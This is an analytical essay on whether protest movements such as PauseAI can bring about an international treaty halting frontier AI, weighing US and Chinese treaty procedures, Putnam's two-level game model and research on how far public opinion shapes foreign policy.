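# Limits of public pressure where AI governance is international or authoritarian

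## The claim that mass movements cannot secure global agreement on AI

Since 2023, campaigners in more than a dozen countries have asked governments to slow or halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many of them want an international treaty, because a country that stopped alone would fall behind the others. Their main tool is mass mobilization, which means organizing large numbers of ordinary people to press for a policy through protest, voting, petitions or contact with representatives. Mobilization works on politicians who need votes, but a treaty would also need the agreement of China, whose leaders do not stand in competitive elections, and the cooperation of generals and intelligence officials whom voters cannot remove.

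As of December 2026, American companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind. A limit on only one of the two countries would leave the other free to overtake it or pull further ahead.

The main alternative to mobilization is elite persuasion, which means changing policy by convincing the officials, advisers, scientists or executives who make or shape the decision. Which method works better depends a good deal on the decision maker's exposure to public opinion, meaning how much they gain or lose from public approval or disapproval of a decision. A legislator with a narrow majority has a lot of exposure, while the head of a military AI program has hardly any direct exposure.

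### The argument, step by step

The case against relying on public pressure goes like this:

1. No agreement can limit frontier AI worldwide without the consent of both the United States and China.
2. China's leaders face no competitive election.
3. Small groups of officials settle treaties and the military uses of AI, and they do so in private.
4. So public pressure cannot produce a global agreement unless someone also persuades elites and conducts diplomacy.

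Premise 1 holds for ambitious agreements but is weaker for more modest ones. A worldwide halt would need both countries, but European states could adopt a common testing standard without either of them.

Premise 2 is true, but it is about elections, and the conclusion depends on how vulnerable leaders are to public pressure. A government that holds no free elections can still fear public anger and adjust some policies in response. How vulnerable China's leaders are to public pressure on AI still has to be investigated.

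Premise 3 conflates secrecy with insulation from public pressure. The two governments held talks on AI in 2026. An American president who negotiates in secret still has to bring a treaty to the Senate and face voters afterwards. The security establishment (the military, the intelligence agencies, and the officials and contractors who work with them) is better insulated, since much of its work is secret and its staff do not run for office.

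The premises support only the claim that public pressure is not enough on its own. It could still be useful, because Premise 1 requires American consent as well as Chinese, and the United States holds elections.

### What the conclusion could mean

On its weakest reading, the conclusion means only that officials must negotiate any treaty and draft its terms, such as verification clauses. This is trivially true, and no campaign group disputes it.

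A more interesting reading is that someone outside government must persuade the officials. This could be false, because officials sometimes change their minds without any outside advocate, as a result of an accident, a warning from their own intelligence services or a conversation with a foreign counterpart. If outsiders are necessary, it is still unclear who they should be and whether a visible public movement at home makes officials more or less willing to listen to them.

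The claim has practical consequences if it means that advocates should move money and people from campaigns to diplomacy. That does not follow from the need for persuasion, because both kinds of work might be necessary. The choice would then depend on what the next dollar or year of someone's time would achieve in each. The claim also assumes that the resources can move. Money can, but most of what a protest group has is volunteers' free time, and being willing to march on a Saturday does not make someone available for confidential talks with Chinese scientists. A funder could accept that elite persuasion is unavoidable and still consistently give the next grant to a campaign.

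### PauseAI's route from protest to treaty

In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, explains how protest is supposed to lead to a treaty. The group wants a global halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It says that 86% of AI researchers consider the control problem real and important, and that most people already want AI to slow down, which polls support. It blames the lack of a pause on the race between companies and between countries, a lack of urgency, and the difficulty of grasping a danger of this size.

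PauseAI plans to grow first, because a larger group can hold more protests, which bring press coverage and new members. Volunteers write to politicians and meet them, asking them to put AI risk on the agenda and draft a treaty. PauseAI expects politicians to open negotiations, probably at a summit, once they know about the risk, see public support and feel responsible. A small group of countries would sign first and others would follow. As precedents, PauseAI cites the treaties that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

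The plan is weakest at the step where other countries follow. It does not name China or explain why a country in the race would join. The precedents do not help much, because neither refrigerants nor blinding lasers offered the kind of economic and strategic lead that, by PauseAI's own account, countries expect from AI.

The plan has a second route that avoids this problem. PauseAI argues that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used to train AI models, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so the whole industry would have to stop if any one of these companies did. PauseAI would therefore lobby the companies and the governments with leverage over them. This would not require Beijing's consent, though Beijing's reaction would certainly matter.

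For their London march in February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug chose a more immediate goal than a treaty. *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, their invitation to the march, describes the first step to a treaty as getting the heads of the top three AI companies to say that they support a pause "in principle". This means they would back a pause if every other player paused at the same time and independent auditors monitored each company and country. PauseAI (2026) counted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as having already said this. Such a statement might change which positions politicians consider respectable. However, it commits an executive to little, because the pause would also depend on Chinese developers, whose consent is the hardest to secure.

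These campaigns combine mass mobilization with elite persuasion. PauseAI treats every volunteer as a potential amateur lobbyist, and a crowd outside a company's office is trying to change an executive's mind. Within a democracy, then, the choice is largely about how much of each to use. The plan has no comparable method for influencing officials in a closed political system.

### How large the protests are

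Two people attended the first protest by PauseAI's British branch, held outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to its director, Joseph Miller (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). A protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. PauseAI put the turnout at more than 300. An independent report, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, estimated 300 at the peak and cited Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. It called those numbers tiny compared with London's recent protests for other causes.

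The movement has grown quickly since then. In September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, Foot reported. On 21 November about a thousand people marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to ask for a treaty pausing the training of the most advanced models (CiudadCCS, *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*). PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far. Two weeks later, the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug brought hundreds of people along a similar route, with demands about both AI and data centers (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

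American protests have been spread across more places, but they have been small where anyone has counted. On 20 October, Irreplaceable, a new organization whose founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labor unions, held a walkout across 50 cities and campuses. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), and dozens of students took part at one campus north of New York City, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). The protesters addressed their demands to Congress.

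If the London marches grew from 300 to 1,000 people in just under nine months, they doubled about every five months. At that rate, a march would reach a million people around the start of 2031, after the period covered by the September warnings. But two counts cannot establish a trend, and the February figure includes Pull the Plug's supporters. A single bad incident could also bring out far more people than any trend predicts. The September surge in sign-ups is evidence for that, but at most one in twenty of those who signed up marched in November.

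AI protests in London have been small, but the subject has still reached Parliament. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to outlaw artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Three days later more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). No London march on AI had by then drawn more than a few hundred people, so crowds can hardly have persuaded the signatories. Their letter, which the campaign group ControlAI published, looks more like the result of lobbying.

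On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "tipping point" and called for global safeguards under a "Manchester Compact", according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). He spoke nine days after the thousand-strong march, so public pressure may have worked, but the timing is equally consistent with the year's hacking incidents having alarmed the government directly. No public evidence so far distinguishes between these explanations. Either way, Britain can propose a compact to the United States and China but cannot agree to it on their behalf.

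### Who doubts the route, and why

Until recently, most people who worked on AI safety preferred to seek influence from inside AI companies, government and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with results including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Several insiders see a mass movement as a threat to such work.

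Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, expects simplistic messages to dominate such a movement and unworkable proposals to confuse the policy debate. He also fears that serious organizations will suffer by association with protesters who look like cranks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, thinks that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would overwhelm the safety cause with passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and gives the dispute over data centers' water use as an example. PauseAI's American branch shares a third worry, that AI will become a partisan issue as climate change did in the United States, and tries to keep its message bipartisan.

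The protests provide some support for Leicht and Nguyen's argument. Transformer found that many marchers in February spoke about water, energy or the fate of illustrators, and one of the signs outside OpenAI in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". People who came for those reasons may be content with a planning restriction, and it is not obvious that their presence helps a politician who wants to limit training runs in two rival countries.

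But the gains from working quietly with policymakers have proved fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and the European Union moved to dilute and delay its AI Act. Opponents of regulation have raised more than $100 million for American elections, and experts who work behind the scenes have no obvious way to counter that. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, argues that movements suit a technology that develops fast and unpredictably. Its research on Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads, credits those unpopular protests with raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Miller takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined popular support with work on lawmakers. But Transformer notes that this campaign took two decades to end the trade and about three more to end slavery itself.

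All these doubts and replies concern a movement's effect on domestic politics, and none depends on China. A disciplined, well-informed, bipartisan movement in Britain and America would fully answer Leicht and Nguyen but would not affect premise 2.

### The agreements on offer

"Global coordination" covers arrangements that ask very different things of very different people. The table runs from the least demanding to the most.

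| Form | What the parties undertake | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Two governments warn each other directly of serious AI accidents or attacks | The two leaders, and the officials who would answer the line |
| Declaration or compact | Governments endorse shared safeguards, usually without legal force | Heads of government and their ministers |
| Common testing standards | Developers run agreed safety tests before they release a model | Regulators and companies in each participating country |
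| Ban among willing states | Each member outlaws superintelligence on its own territory | The members' governments and parliaments |
| Chip supply pause | Chip companies, or the governments with power over them, cut off supply | A few companies or their governments; China's consent is unnecessary |
| Verified halt | All countries stop training beyond an agreed level and admit auditors | Leaders, legislatures and security establishments in the United States, China and any other country able to train such models |

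Burnham's compact appears to belong near the top of the table. The lawmakers' letter asked for a "coalition of the willing", which could begin as a ban among willing states. Voters in a democracy can plausibly push their own government to join either one, and the four-step argument is weak against such a plan.

PauseAI wants a verified halt. In the United States, that would normally require a Senate vote on ratification, the domestic act that makes a signed treaty binding on a country, and the public could press senators on that vote. Verification would also require auditors inside Chinese computing centers and American military ones, and the people who control access to those sites are the least exposed to public opinion in either country.

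## Listing the decisions an agreement needs and who takes them

A binding treaty to halt frontier AI would need at least seven decisions in each country: to put the subject on the agenda, settle a negotiating position, sign the text, ratify it, write domestic rules, let inspectors in, and stay in the treaty for as long as the danger lasts. Voters can directly punish only a few of the people who make these decisions. The exposure ratings in the table are rough judgments.

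| Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | The president. High exposure, especially before an election | The Communist Party's top leaders. No electoral exposure |
| Negotiating position | The president, advised by diplomats, the military and intelligence agencies. Moderate exposure for the president, very little for the advisers | The ministries that draft the text, the State Council (the cabinet) and the Party leadership. Low exposure |
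| Signature | The president or an envoy. Moderate exposure | An envoy whom the State Council appoints. Low exposure |
| Ratification | Two-thirds of the Senate, then the president. High exposure | The legislature's Standing Committee, following the Party leadership. Low exposure |
| Domestic rules | Congress and federal agencies. High exposure for Congress, low for the agencies | Ministries and local governments. Officials answer mainly to their superiors |
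| Verification | The president, and whoever controls the computing sites. Low exposure for the security establishment and companies | The top leaders, and whoever controls the sites. Low exposure |
| Staying in | In practice, the president alone. Moderate exposure | The same bodies that concluded the treaty. Low exposure |

### Agenda, negotiating position and signature

American presidents have almost complete control of a treaty until it reaches the Senate. According to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for Congress, the Supreme Court regards the power to negotiate as the president's alone. George Washington went to the Senate for advice on a treaty in 1789 and found the visit so frustrating that he reportedly vowed never to repeat it. He soon stopped consulting senators during negotiations. Members of Congress can still hold hearings and write letters, but they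 cannot open talks with China, so a movement that persuaded Congress but not the president would not get a treaty.

Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs), the Foreign Ministry drafts the Chinese text, alone or with another department. The State Council must approve the draft, and must approve it again if the talks change it significantly. On AI, that other department could be the Ministry of Science and Technology or the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online services. The officials who write the first draft probably have more influence over its details than anyone outside the top leadership.

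The Party leadership has the final say on anything important. Under regulations in force since January 2023, officials must report a treaty to the Party's Central Committee before concluding it if it involves vital national interests, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). A limit on frontier AI would almost certainly qualify. The full committee has about 200 voting members and usually meets once or twice a year, so in practice the decision would rest with Xi Jinping and the few people around him. Local governments need special authorization to make treaties under the same regulations, so campaigners could not start with a sympathetic city and work upward.

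### Ratification, and ways around the Senate

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it when all 100 vote. The Senate has approved arms control treaties this way, including a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. But one party rarely holds 67 seats, so a treaty normally needs votes from both. Only about a third of the seats are up for election every two years, so many of the senators a movement needs will not face voters soon. The Senate can also attach conditions, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty. If the Senate amends the text itself, China has to agree to the change.

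Presidents usually avoid the two-thirds Senate vote. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the country without it. Some rest on the president's own constitutional powers, like the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War, and some on an earlier treaty. Others rest on an ordinary act of Congress, which needs majorities in both houses and, in practice, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The United States used this route in 1972 for SALT I, a five-year interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons.

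SALT I is an encouraging precedent for an AI agreement, but the president could not just choose the easiest way to approve one. A 1961 law generally bars the executive from accepting militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. When the Senate approved several later arms treaties, it declared that it would consider such limits only as treaties. It is unclear whether a cap on training AI models would count as a limit on armaments. A halt that covered military computing centers plausibly would, but a common testing standard for commercial models probably would not. Courts may never settle this, since an appeals court refused to decide whether the North American Free Trade Agreement should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, calling that a political question.

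Lighter agreements need even less approval. Presidents claim the power to make non-binding commitments without Congress, and an incident channel could take this form. Since 2023 the executive has had to report significant non-binding commitments to Congress, but not those based on military or intelligence authority. The two militaries could therefore set up a channel without a vote and perhaps without public notice, which would leave the public little opportunity to block or demand one.

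China also has more than one way to approve an agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify political treaties, treaties that conflict with Chinese law, and any others whose parties agree they need ratification. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself. The Standing Committee has 175 members and acts for the full congress during most of the year. NPC Observer's *FAQs*, a guide from a website that follows the legislature, lists only one bill that the committee has voted down, an amendment to the highway law, and four that it shelved indefinitely. According to the guide, the committee is unlikely to depart from a decision by the Party leadership, so lobbying its members against the leadership's wishes would be close to pointless.

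The same arrangement lets China ratify quickly. China signed the convention founding the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) on 30 May 2025. Ratification was on the agenda for the Standing Committee's session of 24 to 27 June (NPC Observer, 2025), and the committee approved it at that session (IOMed, 2025). This was an easy case, because China was a founding member and gave up little.

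The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, is a better test. China abstained when the United Nations adopted it in 2013, and the Standing Committee voted to join in 2020, after President Trump had vowed to withdraw the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Wendy Wu, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, interpreted the vote as a sign that Beijing wanted to look responsible on the world stage. In October 2025 the committee also ratified a treaty protecting the high seas (Caixin's *China Ratifies U.N. High Seas Treaty* (2025)). These votes show that China can join global agreements without anything like a contested Senate campaign. But none of the three treaties required China to give up a technology that its leaders see as central to national power.

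### How domestic politics limits a negotiator

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) set out the standard model of how domestic approval affects international talks. It describes a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with foreign governments and with people at home who can block the result. A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that those people would accept. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap.

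Domestic approval in this model includes much more than a formal vote. A ministry, an army or a labor union can have a veto if the government needs its cooperation to carry out the deal. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. The model therefore applies to China too, even though the Standing Committee is not much of an obstacle. A deal there would need the consent of Party leaders, the military and perhaps the ministries that run technology policy.

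A small win-set makes a deal less likely, but it can help a negotiator get better terms. During talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the new treaty. Panama had to take this seriously because the Senate could reject it. Putnam argues that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship have more difficulty making such a claim, because the other side knows that their leaders can overrule opposition at home. On this reasoning, one-party rule makes it easier for China to accept a deal but harder for it to convince others that domestic opposition limits what it can concede.

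The arithmetic is easier to see on a scale of strictness from 0 (no limits on AI) to 100 (a complete halt, with inspectors at every large computing site). The numbers below are invented and are not estimates of either country's real position.

| Situation | The United States accepts | China accepts | Possible treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 to 40 | 30 to 70 | 30 to 40 |
| A pro-treaty movement grows | 10 to 60 | 30 to 70 | 30 to 60 |
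| The American public turns hawkish | 10 to 25 | 30 to 70 | None |

China's range stays the same throughout, but American opinion still determines whether a treaty is possible and how strict it can be. At the starting point, a treaty is possible without the movement, and the movement makes a stricter one possible. In the hawkish case, no treaty is possible at first, but raising the American limit from 25 to just over 30 would allow a weak one. Mobilization in one country can therefore matter a lot, even if it persuades nobody in Beijing.

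The same numbers illustrate the bargaining advantage. Suppose the American negotiator wants the loosest treaty and the Chinese negotiator wants the strictest. If the Senate would reject anything above 32, the American can honestly refuse to go higher, and the result will lie between 30 and 32. If a movement raises the limit to 60, the American can no longer use that excuse. The president might resent this, but campaigners who want a strict treaty should welcome it. If the limit falls to 25, below the minimum of 30, no treaty is possible.

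If China would instead accept only 70 to 90, the same movement, having raised the American limit to 60, would achieve nothing unless it raised the limit by another 10 points or someone changed minds in Beijing. The case for elite persuasion in China is strongest when China's range is the obstacle, and the case for campaigning in America is strongest when the Senate is. An advocate who does not know which of these holds cannot know where to spend more money.

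Putnam's analysis raises three complications for the hopeful version of this story:

- **Campaigns can mobilize opponents too.** Putnam argues that making an issue political often brings in people who care less about the cost of having no agreement, as seems to have happened over the Panama Canal. In 1919 President Wilson toured the country to build support for the Versailles Treaty, and the Senate still rejected it. A campaign for an AI treaty could likewise wake up the hawks.
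- **The leader has a personal veto.** By Putnam's account, perhaps 80% of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also accept. Wilson refused them. In the example above, a president who personally rejects anything stricter than 20 prevents a deal, however much the movement grows.
- **Foreign pressure needs allies inside the government.** At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan promised new efforts to grow faster, and the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority within each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, posed as reluctant while privately favoring the stimulus.

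The Bonn case suggests that outsiders might shift China's range by strengthening officials who already favor limits on AI. But the Bonn governments were allies discussing economics. Putnam expected foreign persuasion to work less often in military matters, and to risk a backlash when it came from an adversary. American protesters making demands of Beijing would be a poor substitute for Chinese officials arguing for limits themselves.

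A movement could still influence Beijing indirectly. Putnam distinguishes a government that chooses to break its word from one that cannot get its promise approved at home, and argues that fear of the second makes the other side demand more before it signs. Visible, bipartisan American support would make Senate approval seem more likely, and China might then demand less. This is a plausible inference rather than a finding about AI. Putnam built his model from historical cases, most of them involving Western democracies, and called for research to test it.

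### Where a treaty could fail inside China

Approval in Beijing would not guarantee compliance elsewhere in China, because regulators and developers would still have to carry out the agreement. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from ControlAI, which published the British lawmakers' letter, begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. During that time, countries would ban systems that improve other AIs or can escape their environments. Developers would need licenses for models above a certain size, measured largely by the computing power used in training. National regulators, independent of political decision-making, could stop training runs, revoke licenses and prosecute offenders.

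That independence is hard to imagine in China, where regulators work under Party direction and often enforce AI rules selectively, in campaigns that follow political priorities. If the leadership wanted a company to succeed, a regulator might accept a slightly incomplete training report and then a weaker safety test. China's civil nuclear industry offers a more realistic model. Its regulators sit inside Party-led ministries, but the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects the industry under a treaty. This approach requires competent officials whose work outsiders can check, but it does not require political independence.

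Local governments are another weak point. Beijing writes the rules but leaves much of the enforcement to local officials, who gain from growth, investment and prestige. During the 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Local officials have similar reasons to protect the AI industry. Anhui province backs iFlytek, a speech and language AI company, and Guizhou has attracted large cloud computing centers. A province with a prized AI company could delay an inspection or help the company control what inspectors see.

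Companies could also evade the treaty on their own. A developer might train several models, each below the licensing limit, on chips bought through unofficial channels, and then try to combine them. How well this would work is uncertain, but there are simpler ways around a limit on training. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, and a model can perform better if it uses more computation when answering. Internal review boards may do little to prevent such evasion. Internal oversight at Pinduoduo, a large Chinese retailer, did not stop the company from releasing apps that exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect excessive user data.

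How serious these problems would be is hard to judge, because the evidence comes from other industries. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of power and many specialized chips in a few places, so inspectors might find it easier to monitor than thousands of factories. American companies would also have reasons to cheat, and American officials would have reasons to look away. The Chinese case is most distinctive in its remedy. Beijing can discipline provinces and companies through means such as its own inspection teams and the Party committees inside many firms, but it will use them to enforce the treaty only if its leaders want the treaty to work. Signing to please other governments would not be enough. More central control also would not stop cheating that Beijing itself had ordered.

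Voters can influence what Congress does about the treaty even after the Senate approves it. Many international agreements need new legislation before American courts can enforce them, so a treaty could win 67 votes in the Senate and then stall in the House. *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, explains that Congress can also override a treaty in domestic law later, although this would put the country in breach of its international obligations.

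### Staying in

The Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to enter a treaty but does not mention leaving one. On 7 January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave more than 60 international agreements and organizations, including the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, expect the decision to stand, because Congress has not acted and courts have avoided the question. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's withdrawal from a defense treaty with Taiwan without deciding whether he had the power. President George W. Bush also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without Congress's approval, and a lawsuit against him failed.

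Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues that leaving an international agreement should require the same kind of approval as joining it. No court has adopted this rule. The mainstream legal view, according to Just Security, is that a president may withdraw if international law permits it and neither Congress nor the Senate has imposed a limit. Congress could try to impose one. But when it required advance notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites, the Justice Department called the requirement interference with the president's powers.

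Executive agreements are at least as fragile. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again when Trump returned. Nevitt and Patel argue that such reversals have damaged American credibility with allies and adversaries. The legal uncertainty has one advantage for supporters of a treaty, because a later president could probably rejoin the climate convention using the Senate's 1992 approval, without a new vote.

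China's treaty law requires withdrawal to follow the same procedure as entry, but this is a weak safeguard when the same leaders control every step. A more practical restraint is what China would lose by leaving, such as access to advanced foreign chips. That loss would shrink as Chinese manufacturers improved. The United States might have even less to lose because its position in AI chips is stronger.

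The 20-year moratorium in *A Narrow Path* would span five American presidential elections, and any of the winners could probably end it. Campaigners would have to keep withdrawal politically damaging long after the signing. Chinese negotiators would have to decide how much to concede for a promise that the next president might not keep.

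## Estimating how far voters reach foreign and military policy

The high exposure ratings for the American president and Congress are based on the assumption that politicians who can lose an election will listen to voters about treaties and weapons. That assumption may be wrong, because a senator can often satisfy voters on prices and health care and then act freely on arms control. If most senators do this, the argument against relying on public pressure applies to Washington almost as much as to Beijing.

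### Whose views American officials share

The best-known test, Jacobs and Page's *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2005), is discouraging for campaigners. It used surveys that the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations ran from 1974 to 2002. The council put many of the same questions to ordinary Americans, to policymakers in Congress and the executive branch, and to leaders in fields such as business, labor and research. Jacobs and Page estimated how well each group's answers predicted the policymakers' answers, holding the other groups' answers constant. They also checked whether a group's views in one survey predicted policymakers' views in a later one.

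Internationally oriented business leaders had the strongest and most consistent influence by this measure. Experts came next, although Jacobs and Page warn that business may influence the experts too. Labor had a smaller effect, and the general public had considerably less, except under particular conditions. The order was much the same for economic, military and diplomatic questions, with some variation between the House, the Senate and the executive branch. In later work, Page and Jacobs found many large gaps between the public and foreign policy officials over 30 years, and the gaps did not tend to close.

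The study measures what policymakers told an interviewer, and a senator may tell the Chicago Council one thing and vote another way before an election. Agreement between business leaders and officials is also poor evidence of influence, because they often have similar educations and read the same newspapers, so they could reach the same view without either persuading the other. And the surveys could only cover policies that someone was discussing. If officials had already dropped a proposal because they feared voters, the data would not show that influence.

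Experiments avoid the problem of shared backgrounds because the researchers control what each politician hears about public opinion. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) described a crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and randomly varied what they were told about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when the public favored it, and they expected serious consequences for defying the public. In a second experiment, Israeli and American citizens judged invented parties and candidates. Security policy mattered to them as much as economic or religious policy, and far more than a candidate's race, gender or experience.

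So voters may care about foreign policy more than the opening worry implied, at least when the question is whether to go to war. Most questions in the Chicago surveys were much less dramatic, which may be why the public seemed to matter so little. An AI treaty could raise either kind of question. Voters would notice a proposal to halt frontier AI after a disaster, but probably not a dispute over how auditors count chips.

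Politicians also have to rely on their own impressions of what voters want. American foreign policy elites tend to believe that the public is more isolationist than it is, and they may dismiss polls that contradict this belief. A campaign could therefore have some effect by convincing officials that voters already support international action, even if it changes no voter's mind.

### Similar opinion in four democracies, with different results

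In *Public Opinion, Domestic Structure, and Foreign Policy in Liberal Democracies*, Risse-Kappen (1991) compared how the United States, France, West Germany and Japan responded to the Soviet Union in the 1980s. All four faced the same change in Soviet policy, from an arms buildup and the invasion of Afghanistan to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and troop withdrawals. Public opinion followed broadly similar trends in the four countries, but their policies differed a lot.

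He attributed the difference to domestic structure, meaning how centralized a country's institutions are, how divided and well organized its society is, and how parties and interest groups connect the two.

| Country | How it made foreign policy | How policy compared with public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Agencies and Congress shared power, and interest groups had easy access | Policy broadly followed opinion, but the coalitions behind it kept shifting |
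| West Germany | Strong parties and social organizations bargained toward a consensus | Policy followed opinion, and the changes lasted |
| Japan | The bureaucracy, the ruling party and organized interests sought consensus | Opinion set outer limits, which leaders stretched |
| France | The president dominated, and social organizations were weak and divided | Policy had little connection with opinion |

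France and the United States make the clearest contrast. In December 1987, just after the superpowers signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, 55% of Americans and 54% of the French thought that the Soviet Union was becoming more trustworthy. When President George H. W. Bush took office in 1989, his officials reviewed Ronald Reagan's policy and leaned toward more caution. The public reacted badly, and by June Bush was promising firm support for Gorbachev. The French government remained cautious and sometimes hostile, and apparently suffered little politically for it.

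Even in France, though, the president once responded to public opinion. François Mitterrand endorsed the missile treaty in 1987 over the objections of his foreign and defense ministers. He faced an election the next year and apparently knew that the treaty was popular. A campaign in such a system has few people to persuade and only a short period before an election in which to do it.

The German case is more relevant to a treaty that has to last for decades. Chancellor Willy Brandt won the 1972 election mainly on *Ostpolitik*, his policy of reconciliation with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The opposition Christian Democrats campaigned against it again in 1980 and lost. Their leader, Helmut Kohl, then accepted the policy, two years before he became chancellor. Risse-Kappen concluded that Germans had less direct influence than Americans but that their influence lasted longer, because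 strong parties turned public opinion into a settled position. Movements can easily gain access to American institutions, but those institutions do little to preserve what the movements win.

Public opinion rarely dictated a decision in any of the four countries. It mainly strengthened one elite group against another. In Washington between 1982 and 1984, for example, public opposition to Reagan's early policies helped pragmatic conservatives in the State Department gain ground on hardliners in the Pentagon. Jacobs and Page's method could easily miss such an effect, since the public would matter by deciding which officials prevailed. The effect also makes the choice between campaigning and elite persuasion less stark, because advisers who already favor an AI treaty need public support to make their advice politically safe, and public worry needs such advisers to turn it into a negotiating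 text.

The American record is also less bleak when measured by change over time. Risse-Kappen cites earlier work by Page and Robert Shapiro, who compared shifts in public opinion with shifts in policy from 1935 to 1979. When opinion changed sharply on an issue that people noticed, policy usually moved in the same direction, in foreign and domestic affairs alike. In at least half of the cases, opinion changed before policy did. Policy can respond to large shifts in opinion and still remain some distance from what most people want.

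Four countries in one decade are a thin basis for a general rule. Opinion also differed among them: most Japanese people still did not trust Moscow in 1987, and Americans were more hawkish than the others early in the decade. France had its own nuclear weapons and was not due to receive new American missiles, so its citizens had less to protest about. Risse-Kappen also left authoritarian governments out of the comparison, so it can't show whether its findings hold in China.

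### American opinion on AI and what Washington has done

American opinion on AI leans strongly toward concern. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Few foreign policy questions produce majorities like these in both parties.

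Federal policy has moved in the same direction, but mostly through promises. On 29 September companies and President Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). These commitments do not slow AI development, and the companies can abandon them without breaking the law.

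Congress has gone further on paper. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much else they would require:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
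- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

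The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the 64% seem to want, but it has only one Republican backer despite the Republican majority in the poll. This looks like the gap that Page and Jacobs described, but it could also be delay, since Congress is slow even when its members agree. The next year will provide better evidence of which it is than the last few months have.

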